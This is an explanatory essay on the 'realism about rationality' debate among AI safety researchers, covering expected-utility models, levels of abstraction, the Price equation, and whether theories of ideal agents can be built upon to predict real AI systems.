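# Realism about rationality, and whether models of ideal agents hold across levels of abstraction

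## Rational agents, levels of abstraction and what realism claims

Realism about rationality is the view that rationality has a simple and precise general theory, and that real reasoners approximate a well-defined ideal to varying degrees. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, coined the name in 2018 for a way of thinking he did not share. Most of the people who then debated it work on AI safety, but economists, philosophers and statisticians have long modelled decision-makers as ideal agents and disagreed about how far to trust the model. The debate here is about whether such a model still predicts well when people apply it to larger and coarser things (a firm instead of a clerk, a market instead of a firm), or build further theories and machines on it.

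### The idealised rational agent

An idealised rational agent is a model of a decision-maker with consistent probabilities and utilities who picks the option with the highest expected utility. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes some state of the world to be. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action *a* is

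EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over every state *s* the world might be in, P(*s*) is the probability of that state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of having done *a* if *s* turns out to be the case. (This version assumes that the action does not change the probabilities.)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in either weather, since the agent stays dry but has to lug the thing about. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Then:

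- carrying: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8
- leaving: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

So the agent carries the umbrella. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). This equals 8, the value of carrying it, when *p* is 0.2, so the agent should switch from leaving to carrying at that point. The scale of the utilities is a convention. Doubling every number and adding five changes the totals to 21 and 19 but doesn't change the choice or the switching point.

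Someone whose beliefs are inconsistent can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose he gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather a probability of 0.8. He should then consider 30 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 80 pence a fair price for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. If he buys both, he spends £1.10 and receives £1 whether or not it rains. Decision theorists call this a Dutch book. There is a similar argument about preferences. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he began with, three pence poorer. The dispute over realism is partly about how much these arguments prove. Among the ideas that come naturally to a realist, Ngo listed the view that contradictory beliefs or preferences are really bad even in someone who is very good at avoiding such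 traps.

The word "ideal" also has two meanings. A physicist who ignores friction is simplifying, without implying that real surfaces should be frictionless. An epistemologist who describes a believer with unlimited computing power and instant revision of beliefs may be simplifying in the same way, or may be describing a standard of perfection that actual believers fail to meet. The umbrella model can be read both ways. It simplifies by leaving out the effort of thinking, but it also suggests that anyone with those utilities who leaves the umbrella behind at *p* = 0.3 has made a mistake. A simplification only has to be useful, whereas a standard of perfection requires that there be such a thing as perfect rationality. Theories of bounded rationality, which concern agents with limited time, memory and computing power, restore some of what the simple model omits.

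### Levels of abstraction, precision and accuracy

A level of abstraction is a way of describing a system that keeps some details and drops others. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full mechanical description would give the position and velocity of each. The temperature gives only a quantity proportional to the average energy of the molecules' random motion. An enormous number of combinations of positions and velocities give the same temperature. Moving up a level by treating many detailed states as one is called coarse-graining.

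Describing air by its temperature works extremely well. Heating a sealed, rigid flask of air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure inside by a tenth, wherever the individual molecules are. The details that temperature leaves out hardly affect the answers to an engineer's questions about the flask.

People can also describe human affairs at several levels: neurons, a person with beliefs and wants, a household, a company, a state. The umbrella model is already far above the level of neurons. Economists often go higher and apply the same formula to a company, as though it had a single set of probabilities and utilities. The definition of an agent doesn't guarantee that this will work. It might work as temperature does, or the omitted details might determine the result.

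We need to distinguish precision from accuracy to judge whether a coarser description has kept its predictive power. A theory is precise if its predictions are narrow and accurate if they are true. A forecast that tomorrow's high in London will be between −10 and 40 degrees is accurate on almost any day of the year, but it is useless for deciding what to wear. A forecast of 17.3 degrees is precise, but it is inaccurate if the temperature reaches 22.

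If the probabilities and utilities are fixed in advance, the umbrella model predicts that the person always carries the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.2 and never when it is below. Someone who only glances at the sky and grabs the umbrella when it looks dark will often break that rule. An economist could instead claim only that people carry umbrellas more often when rain is more likely, which is probably true but much less precise. Or the economist could choose the utilities afterwards to fit whatever the person did, but a model that can fit any behavior predicts nothing. A defender of the rational-agent model can switch between these versions without noticing, so praise for the model's success means little unless we know which version was successful.

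### How the dispute arose

The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* dates the phrase to September 2018 and notes that the general idea had circulated earlier under other names, perhaps including "the intelligibility of intelligence". The title includes "something like" because the participants don't even agree on what their disagreement is.

In his essay, Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define in an exact equation, or like evolutionary fitness, which biologists cannot compute from an organism's basic traits. He listed several ideas that he thought appealed to the same mindset: that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an "agent", that a given body of evidence fixes one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that some kinds of moral reasoning are correct in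 the way mathematics is. Without calling all of these ideas false, he said he was fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, but less optimistic about using it to describe intelligent thought.

Ngo's argument grew out of a conversation about ethics. He had suggested to a friend that evolution left people with a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it might be fine to live with some contradictions among them. The friend thought this was like having a hunch that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo replied that morality was closer to taste in food, where a person may wish for tidy preferences but ignore that wish when a taste is strong enough. The friend then imagined Ngo scaled up into a far more intelligent being, whose thinking the contradiction would wreck. Ngo doubted that there was any single correct way to scale him up. The friend was relying on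 an ideal version of a person that Ngo denied had been defined.

Ngo said that his scepticism about realism was closely tied to his scepticism about agent foundations, the research for which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, had become known. Agent foundations seeks a mathematical theory of agents, often in the hope of making advanced AI safer. If rationality has no tidy theory, searching for one looks like a poor use of scarce researchers.

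The fullest debate came around the turn of 2020, when users of the forum LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2018. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, said he disliked the essay because it presented realism as the point on which judgements of MIRI's work depended, and he thought his own judgement would barely change if he gave realism up. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with three things he thought one had to believe to do this research as a way of reducing risk from AI: that there is more to learn about ideal agents, that learning it would let people build AI systems they understand better, and that the knowledge would arrive in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first, half accepted the second, and did not believe the third. He said realism was the best argument he knew for believing all three.

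Demski was also pessimistic about the timing. But he was even more pessimistic about building safe AI without such understanding, so he worked on the assumption that it could arrive. That is a coherent reason to do the research, and it depends at least as much on how badly one thinks the alternatives will go as on one's view of the nature of rationality.

### Four claims under one name

The word "realism" was part of the trouble. Demski pointed out that tables and chairs are real although nobody has a precise mathematical theory of them. Likewise, someone can accept that intelligence is real but doubt that it has a mathematical theory worth finding. Daniel Filan, a former MIRI intern, later judged the original essay unfit for its purpose, partly because he, Shah and Demski had used "realism about rationality" in different senses throughout a long thread.

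At least four claims travel under the name:

1. A simple general theory of intelligence exists.
2. The ideal limit of intelligence is well defined.
3. The theory is precise enough to build on.
4. The theory would help with real AI systems.

Ngo wanted a theory of rationality that is both simple and powerful. A short formula is not enough to show that such a theory exists, since expected utility has had one for a long time without settling the question. Ngo set aside AIXI for this reason. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that has unlimited computing power and uses it to weigh every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. It covers every case in principle, but he compared it to physics considered as a theory of biology. Everything in a frog obeys physics, yet one learns very little about frogs from the basic equations.

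Ngo came to regard the claim about the ideal limit as central. One can rank people by intelligence without supposing that perfect intelligence exists, just as one can rank buildings by height without believing in a perfectly tall building. He chose "rationality" over "intelligence" for the name because people do speak of perfect rationality as though it were a definite thing. In a note he later put at the top of the essay, he wrote that the core disagreement is about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems they actually worry about. Demski conceded some of this. He had his own doubts about the limit, and said agent foundations had inherited the notion of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory (the theory behind the umbrella sum) and then tried to drag it down to earth. Ngo replied that this effort would achieve little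 if the notion was incoherent to begin with.

Shah preferred to set aside realism and ask whether any theory of rationality is precise enough for people to build further abstractions on top of it, and Demski accepted this as a better statement of their difference. *Something like realism about rationality* expresses uncertainty about what "precise" and "relatively imprecise" mean here. The confusion is reasonable, because Demski had distinguished two things that a precise model of agency could be. One is an understanding complete enough for engineers to build an agent from scratch out of any suitable material. The other is the ability to predict roughly what an agent will do before anyone runs it. A programmer can write every line of a learning system and still not know exactly what it will learn from a complicated environment. Demski expected predictive theories to be much more approximate.

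Whether a theory of rationality would be useful is partly separate from the other realist claims. The case for MIRI's research quoted in *Something like realism about rationality* rests on the hope that a basic grasp of, say, counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if one acted otherwise) would help in a general way with many different failures in the first very capable systems. That hope does not depend on extreme precision. Conversely, an exact theory might help nobody, because it came too late or because it fitted only machines built according to it. The same page proposes the second possibility as an extra step in the sceptic's argument. It also suggests that Ngo doubts that a mathematical theory can exist while Shah doubts that having one would help, but this division is too neat, because Shah's doubt rested largely on his guess that the theory would stay imprecise, with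 too many levels of building or inference between it and a working AI system.

The main participants held roughly these positions. In 2018 Ngo doubted that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence existed, and doubted even more that its ideal limit made sense. Shah guessed, with what he called weak confidence, that theories of rationality would remain too imprecise to build on and so would do little for real AI systems. Filan expected a neat mathematical theory of ideal rationality that mattered in practice, and a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, though he later withdrew his endorsement of the comment that said this. Demski expected something rougher, with idealised models and inputs that are hard to measure, but thought people could build on it and would need it for safety. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, held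 that a simple general theory must exist because people arrive at every other theory by the rules of rationality. She also held that AI safety needs such a theory.

Ngo has since come much closer to the view he was criticising. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he now describes the principles of agency as scale-free, meaning that they apply both to small agents and to the larger agents that those small agents make up.

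## Whether rationality resembles momentum or fitness

Ngo's 2018 essay contrasts momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it, for instance that a collision leaves the total unchanged. Fitness has no such formula, and Ngo did not think biologists had merely failed to find one. A beetle's fitness depends on almost everything about the beetle and the place where it lives, so a correct formula would have to describe all of that.

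He expected intelligence to be like fitness in this respect, mainly because every known example of it is messy, including brains, human concepts and inferences, and neural networks, the closest thing to a brain that engineers had built. He granted that people do well at many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that intelligence has some general basis. But a rat can thrive in a city unlike anything its ancestors met without its fitness being any easier to formalize. He also doubted by default that intelligence has a neat formal theory, because most things don't have one.

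Another comparison in the essay bears more directly on whether a model holds beyond the cases it came from. People predict one another fairly well by assuming that others have beliefs and goals. If a neighbour wants milk and believes the shop closes at six, she will probably set out before six. Ngo asked what happens when someone applies this model to a far more intelligent agent with the same beliefs and goals, or bases a moral theory on it. That might be like using Newton's physics where relativity is more accurate, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about space.

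Newton's formula understates the momentum of a body moving at 30 kilometres a second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, by about five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, its result is 13 per cent too low. A physicist who knows the speed can work out how far to trust the formula. The caveman's belief that moving things stop unless something pushes them works for a sledge but fails for a probe coasting past Jupiter, and he cannot calculate where it will fail. Ngo left his question open, and nobody in the debate offered a quantity that could be used to calculate how far to trust the belief-and-goal model, as speed can for Newton's formula.

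### A theory of all minds, and a description of one

Kosoy thought most of these objections were wrong. She replied that fitness can be defined as the expected number of descendants of an organism or a gene. "Descendant" is a little vaguer than "mass", but it is precise enough under normal conditions. Momentum isn't perfectly precise either, because in general relativity the total momentum of a system has no clear definition unless spacetime becomes flat at great distances, and real spacetime doesn't. Physicists, biologists and economists all build successful mathematical models on imprecise concepts, such as "atom" and "demand".

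Her main argument was that a class of things can have a simple theory even when its individual members are too messy to have one. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. But one can reasonably expect a fairly simple account of planetary physics that describes which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. A human brain is like Africa in that it was shaped by its biological hardware, the environment where it evolved and accident. A theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds, so the messiness of any one mind is not evidence against such a theory.

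This answers Ngo's argument from messiness, but it doesn't yet show that the theory exists. Kosoy's case for that relied on her claim that a theory of rationality is more fundamental than any other theory, including physics. One commenter objected that physics is what is really there and everything else is a model of it. Kosoy answered that physics is also a set of models, and that the preference for simple theories applies to models. Even if she is right, the argument is strongest for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. AIXI already describes such a reasoner, and Ngo had set AIXI aside. He doubted that there is a simple theory of intelligence that works within realistic limits.

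She also disputed how Ngo framed extrapolation. Choosing a powerful machine's goals is a design question, so its designers need to know human goals only as precisely as people have them. If there is no fact about whether people prefer A to B, then it doesn't matter morally which one the machine prefers. This is a good reply about morality, but it doesn't help predict what a much more intelligent agent will do.

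Another commenter, who had once agreed with Kosoy, used matrix multiplication to argue that efficient intelligence might not be simple. Multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, with *n* rows each by the schoolbook method takes a number of steps that grows as *n*³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.8. It multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but uses eighteen additions and subtractions instead of four, and it handles larger matrices by applying the same steps to blocks of them. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this cuts the multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods with an exponent near 2.4 are far more complicated. The commenter concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, even for a clean mathematical problem, so a brain's complexity may be more than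 an accident of biology.

Kosoy thought there was probably either a best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, with a method that people can find, understand and prove optimal, or an endless series of better methods, each longer and harder to find than the last. People could also prove that such a series exists. Either way, mathematicians would understand how hard the problem is, and she expected intelligence to be understandable in the same sense. If intelligence is like the endless series, she added, very capable AI is probably further off, because evolution's search used enormous resources that engineers can't easily match.

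The commenter also worried that machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but has a very long description and is hard to prove anything about. Kosoy said this was because the field is young. People built cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics, she argued, and researchers could already prove guarantees for some algorithms that generalise from samples. The commenter thought some complicated things might be intractable.

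Kosoy's answer defends the existence of a theory of intelligence by changing what one should hope to get from it. A proof that good algorithms must be long and hard to find would count as such a theory, but an engineer who had it might still face a trained system that nobody could understand. She acknowledged this fairly openly, comparing the theory she wanted to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A programmer can use complexity theory to decide whether to look for an exact solution, a special case or a way of sharing the work among many processors, but it doesn't supply the best algorithm. She also doubted that anyone could predict a powerful optimiser's output exactly, because a predictor that came close would need either comparable skill or much more computing power.

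### The Price equation

Filan brought up the Price equation when others in the thread were treating evolution as a loose, informal theory. George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory, derived it around 1970. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, it describes how the average value of a trait changes from parents to offspring:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

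Here *z* is a parent's trait value, and Δ*z* is the average trait value of that parent's offspring minus the parent's own. Relative fitness, *w*, is the parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so its average is always 1. E means the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), and is positive if parents with high trait values tend to leave more offspring.

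The derivation starts with the new mean, E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), in which each parent counts in proportion to its number of offspring. Subtracting the old mean leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because E(*w*) is 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *z*.

Suppose half of a population has trait value 1 and leaves three offspring each, while the other half has trait value 0 and leaves one each. The average is two offspring, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose also that offspring inherit the trait faithfully, which makes Δ*z* zero. Then:

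- E(*wz*) = ½ × 1.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0 = 0.75
- E(*w*)E(*z*) = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Cov(*w*, *z*) = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25

So the mean trait rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting offspring gives the same result, since fifty parents of each kind leave 150 offspring with the trait and 50 without. If a tenth of the carriers' offspring failed to inherit the trait, the last term of the equation would be ½ × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.075, and the mean would rise only to 0.675.

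Kosoy's side can point to all of this as exact mathematics about fitness. It also works when the environment is uncertain, since *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* treats fitness as an expected value and recovers a covariance equation of the same form. But Ngo's side can reply that nobody derived the 3 and the 1 from the animals' traits. Getting those numbers requires either counting offspring or estimating how many there will be from detailed knowledge of the animals, their food and their predators, and Ngo said there was no simple formula for that estimate.

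The equation also predicts much less than it seems to. Gardner calls it a mathematical identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, and values it as a fully general definition of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs that people learn from one another, and concedes that the right-hand side only restates known information. The equation does not predict what will happen in the next generation, whose covariances may differ. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told this.

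Because the population has only two types, the mean determines the whole distribution, and *A stochastic version of the Price equation* notes that an equation of this kind can then be applied generation after generation. Assuming the fitnesses stay at 3 and 1, the mean goes from 0.75 to 0.9 and then to about 0.964. If a new predator that hunts the carriers by sight changes the fitnesses, the forecast is wrong, although the equation still correctly describes what happens.

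According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his own equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population. In the example, the advantage of the trait stays at three to one, but the covariance still falls from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.064 over the three generations because fewer and fewer animals lack the trait.

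*The general version of Hamilton's rule*, a 2025 paper on the rule biologists use to say when natural selection favors helping relatives, argues that a good rule needs meaningful terms, which separate the fixed parameters of a model from the current state of the population. Being correct and general isn't enough to single out one rule, because several rules get the direction of selection right in every case. The same standard fits rationality. Utilities that match a person's choices should also mean something apart from those choices, so that an economist who estimates them in one setting can use them in another.

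An identity can still be useful. Gardner credits Price's equation with largely settling a long dispute over altruism. Some biologists explained altruism by its benefits to relatives and others by its benefits to the group, and the equation showed that the two camps were dividing the same covariance in different ways. A general theory of rationality might likewise clear up confusion without predicting what any particular agent will do.

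### Electromagnetism and the bystander effect

Filan hoped for a theory of bounded rationality "about as mathematically specifiable and neat as electromagnetism", a standard that already allows for measured inputs. Two charges at a given distance attract each other about eighty times more weakly in water than in a vacuum, but electromagnetism doesn't predict this from first principles. To calculate the force, an engineer also needs a measurement of water's permittivity, which describes how water responds to an electric field.

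Demski thought rationality was more likely to resemble fitness. He said that theories of evolution are quite mathematical but make assumptions that are false of real populations, such as non-overlapping generations and perfectly random mating, and he expected theories of agency to be similar. Even AIXI depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and he argued that any theory that accounts for realistic differences in running time must also depend on the hardware. Filan admitted that the language-dependence troubled him, but he hoped a good theory could take the available computing power as an input.

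Demski therefore thought that Ngo's contrast between momentum and fitness was the wrong one. Biologists care a great deal about fitness and don't much mind how approximate it is. He suggested that people might instead be divided by the contrast between momentum and the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when others are present. Experiments support the effect, but it has nothing like the mathematics of population genetics. Filan had imagined a similar alternative to realism, in which theories of rationality are no more precise than theories of liberalism or explanations of why England industrialised first. Demski agreed that it would matter a lot if theories of rationality could never do better than that. Filan was unsure whether a theory of rationality would end up closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics.

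Much of the disagreement over momentum and fitness was about examples, since both sides expected exact mathematics with measured inputs. Electromagnetism and population genetics still differ in how well those measurements apply to new situations. The permittivity of water depends on temperature and the frequency of the field, but engineers can look up how it varies, and the same values hold in every laboratory. The fitness of a dark moth depends on the colour of the local tree trunks, and an advantage can become a disadvantage when the trunks change colour. If an agent's utilities are like permittivity, researchers can measure them once and use them in new situations or at a larger scale. If they are like the moth's fitness, the formula will still hold everywhere, but researchers will have to measure all its inputs again each time.

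### How intelligence functions and what it is

After Demski's criticism, Ngo restated his position and withdrew much of his original claim. He distinguished understanding how something functions from understanding its nature. Someone who studies how fitness works looks at hearts, nerves and circulation, and at what each contributes in actual organisms. An account of its nature replaces the loose idea of "leaving many good offspring" with something exact, such as the change in how common a gene is. People can learn a lot about how something functions before they understand its nature. In the case of electricity, they worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current in a wire is a flow of electrons, but they needed the electrons to explain cases that were puzzling in the older terms.

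Ngo had thought MIRI was trying to learn how intelligence functions. He now thought it was trying to understand the nature of intelligence first, and he no longer denied that intelligence had a nature to understand. He still doubted the method of studying intelligence in the limit, as it becomes arbitrarily great. Einstein learned a lot from thought experiments about the limit of increasing speed, but Ngo wondered whether anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have unlimited numbers of children. He allowed that Thomas Malthus did something similar when he considered how populations grow in the long run, but thought the decisive insights came mostly from observing particular plants and animals. Fitness itself seemed fine to him, but "perfect fitness" made no sense even after biologists had the theory of evolution, and he suspected that perfect rationality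 made no sense either.

Demski pointed out that logical induction, one of MIRI's main results, was about reasoners with limited computing power who improve over time, and not really about the limit. This is a fair correction to Ngo's description of the research, but it doesn't settle whether the limit is coherent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), gives some reason to doubt that it is. They argue against placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent, and expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, the phrase "arbitrarily high intelligence" leaves it unclear which abilities are supposed to increase, and at what rates. Someone could still define an ideal agent as one that is best at everything, but would then have to show that such an agent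 is possible.

### Evidence instead of comparisons

Eight years before Ngo's essay, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) took up much the same question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* and tried to answer it with evidence. They asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence might follow from simple principles, as in physics, or might have to be a collection of solutions to special cases. They argued that the more intelligible intelligence is, the more we should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough and with little warning, and the more likely it is that people can build systems transparent enough to be shown safe. If intelligence is a collection of special-case solutions, progress should be gradual and the systems should be black boxes.

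They worked out what we should observe under each view. If intelligence rests on general principles, evolution should be able to make an animal smarter by adding more of the brain structures it already has, much as an engineer can make a parallel computer faster by adding more of the same circuits. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, that shouldn't work, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

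Other evidence was mixed. People are far better at seeing and finding their way than at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specialised abilities evolve more easily than general ones. AI had advanced sometimes through general methods and sometimes through specialised ones, such as Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues also cited theoretical results. Very short programs can learn to predict any computable source of data, but they need infinite computing power. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm is better than another across all possible worlds, so general intelligence can exist only because the actual world has regularities that recur from task to task. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

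Salamon and colleagues put simple principles and transparent designs at the same end of one scale, but later developments show that evidently one can occur without the other. Engineers now make capable systems by training large neural networks. The same general method produces competence at a great many tasks, as one would expect if intelligence doesn't need a separate trick for each, but the resulting systems are black boxes. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the view that intelligence is intelligible in principle, but grants that the field has advanced by growing AI systems without understanding them. It also allows that a language model such as ChatGPT may have no complete short description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places.

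### The demand for advance predictions

In 2021, Ngo debated the question at length in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky held that expected utility describes something deep about any capable mind. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted, and whether its record in economics was important evidence for it.

Yudkowsky thought economics was much too narrow a source of evidence. He considered the Apollo programme better evidence, because brains that evolved for life on the savanna got people to the Moon. He thought this happened because the coherence in human behaviour is a simple pattern, and simple patterns carry over to new circumstances. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory makes plenty, but people dismiss them as common sense. It predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some outcomes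 more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. He compared these predictions to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy orgasms, which doesn't impress anyone because everyone already knew it.

Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But people tend to overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen, and scientists guard against this by asking for predictions in advance. Ngo said a theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed should be useful in unexpected areas, as probability theory was through applications of the central limit theorem, which shows that the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve whatever the separate effects look like. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could count every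 algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, including the rules for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought that would be too easy a victory, with little bearing on the inner workings of an advanced AI.

I think Ngo had the better argument here, and Yudkowsky's own examples show why. People do trade off what they want against what they expect, but that claim is imprecise, and many weaker theories also imply it. In the formula, people *multiply* probabilities by utilities, and the examples of the savanna and the Moon don't show that they do. But Yudkowsky was right that people must often act on theories without a record of detailed predictions, and he said he held this one less firmly than he would hold thermodynamics. He also made one real advance prediction, which researchers can test: if engineers train a large network until it solves many novel problems,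 it will tend to weight outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood, and roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources among conflicting plans.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in the discussion that followed. If a bacterium uses its resources efficiently, one should be able to assign a value to every substance, including the molecules that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. For example, a bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, and each conversion may use energy. If it ran both conversions at once, it would lose energy, as the tea drinker with circular preferences lost pennies. No values could fit this behavior if energy is worth anything, because B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus the energy spent, and A at least as much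 as B plus the energy spent.

Wentworth presented this as a prediction and knew of no experiments that tested it. He expected exceptions, especially in the networks that cells use for signalling, where burning energy can hold a concentration steady or speed up a response. He thought biologists who found apparent waste should look for a hidden purpose, and that if there was none, this would count heavily against the theory. A critic in the thread worried that this made the theory too easy to defend against counterexamples. The worry is reasonable, since someone who searches long enough can usually think of a purpose. Even clear confirmation would mostly show that natural selection removes waste, which biologists already had reason to expect, and would be little evidence about the goals of very intelligent machines.

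Earlier in the same exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a case in which a powerful abstraction had misled its user. Yudkowsky had written at length about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself and the improved version does so again. AI then advanced a long way because engineers trained networks with enormous computing power. Ngo thought this showed how abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that his argument about self-improvement might still be correct but something else had happened first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers. Ngo replied that such an argument relies on the unstated premise that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant, and that the argument was wrong once this premise was included. Yudkowsky accepted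 this and said people should learn to state such premises aloud.

### What an analogy can establish

An analogy can refute a bad inference, as when *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* compares minds to burning logs. No two logs burn alike, and perhaps nobody will ever predict which ember floats off first, but chemists understand what fire is. So the mess in each brain or neural network doesn't show that there is nothing general to understand. Kosoy's coastline analogy also refutes this inference well.

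Analogies are a much worse guide to how likely rationality is to have a simple theory. One of Ngo's commenters imagined two groups of early astronomers. One was sure the planets followed a simple rule and guessed at circles, while the other expected endless irregularity. The circles were wrong, but the people who eventually found the rule were intellectual successors of the first group. Ngo replied with the examples of sociologists studying happiness and investors studying start-ups. In these fields, people who expect irregularity make progress by experiment, while those who expect simple rules write ever more elegant equations based on unjustified assumptions. Both stories are plausible, but Ngo and the commenter each chose examples whose outcomes they already knew. To learn anything about the odds from such cases, we would need a list of fields chosen without regard to how they turned out,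 and some reason to think that rationality belongs on it.

The same page of the book's supplement makes a more demanding comparison, to a car's differential, the set of gears that lets the wheels turn at different speeds. A model of the gears predicts very precisely how they turn, and its users can see where it stops applying, which is when the teeth wear down and slip. To show that the rational-agent model is like this, someone would have to estimate a person's utilities in one setting, predict her choices in less and less similar settings, and find out when the predictions begin to fail.

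## How errors grow or are corrected as levels are added

In his argument against MIRI's research, Rohin Shah said that people make complicated things in layers, and that each layer is useful because its users can ignore the layers below. An engineer who calculates how a differential turns, for example, doesn't think about the atoms in its gears. Shah tentatively doubted that a theory of rationality could serve as one of those layers.

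### What an imprecise theory can support

Shah's example was addition. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume she will get the sum. In C, a language closer to the machine, whole numbers usually have a fixed size. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it can give −2,147,483,648. A C programmer has to keep this limit in mind, although she can still ignore how the machine adds the bits. Addition in C is therefore a leaky abstraction, meaning a higher-level description whose user must still attend to details it was meant to hide.

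One person can work with an abstraction that has a few leaks. Shah thought leaks do more harm in a group, because talking is slower than thinking and each person has to explain every leak to the next as a caveat. He concluded that people can build on an abstraction only if it gives extremely precise and accurate predictions. Its inputs can be complicated, like the fitnesses in the Price equation, as long as people can estimate them well in practice.

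He then made three claims about rationality:

1. People can use a relatively imprecise theory to build or infer things one level above it, but it is very hard to use one for things two or more levels above.
2. Real AI systems are two or more levels above the theories that MIRI works on.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three are true, MIRI's theories will do little for real AI systems.

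An inference one level above a theory stays close to the theory's own terms. Someone who knows about evolution can explain that doctors shouldn't overuse antibiotics because the bacteria that survive a drug leave descendants that resist it. A search engine is several levels above logic gates, the small circuits that combine ones and zeros. Engineers couldn't have built search engines without gates, but nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about gates. The gates are so predictable that people working several levels up don't have to think about them.

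However, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes the software developer Joel Spolsky's rule that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. Python, for example, gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because the machine stores fractions in binary. Shah's condition must therefore be about how much an abstraction leaks, but he didn't say how much is too much. Rice and Manheim define a theory as precise if it can scale to two or more levels and imprecise if it can't, which makes Shah's first claim true by definition. Testing the claim would require measuring precision separately, by how narrow a theory's predictions are, and then seeing how many levels people had managed to build on the theory.

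### Error bars

Filan agreed with part of this. If each level needs the one below it to meet certain requirements, and those requirements can fail independently, the chance that nothing fails shrinks exponentially as levels are added. If each of ten levels holds with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For all ten to hold with probability 0.95, each would have to hold with probability of about 0.995.

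Adding a second level lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, which is too small a drop to support Shah's sharp line between one level and two. The drop is larger for a much less reliable theory. If each level holds with probability 0.6, two levels both hold with probability 0.36, and three all hold with probability 0.22. So the strength of Shah's first claim depends on how unreliable the theory is.

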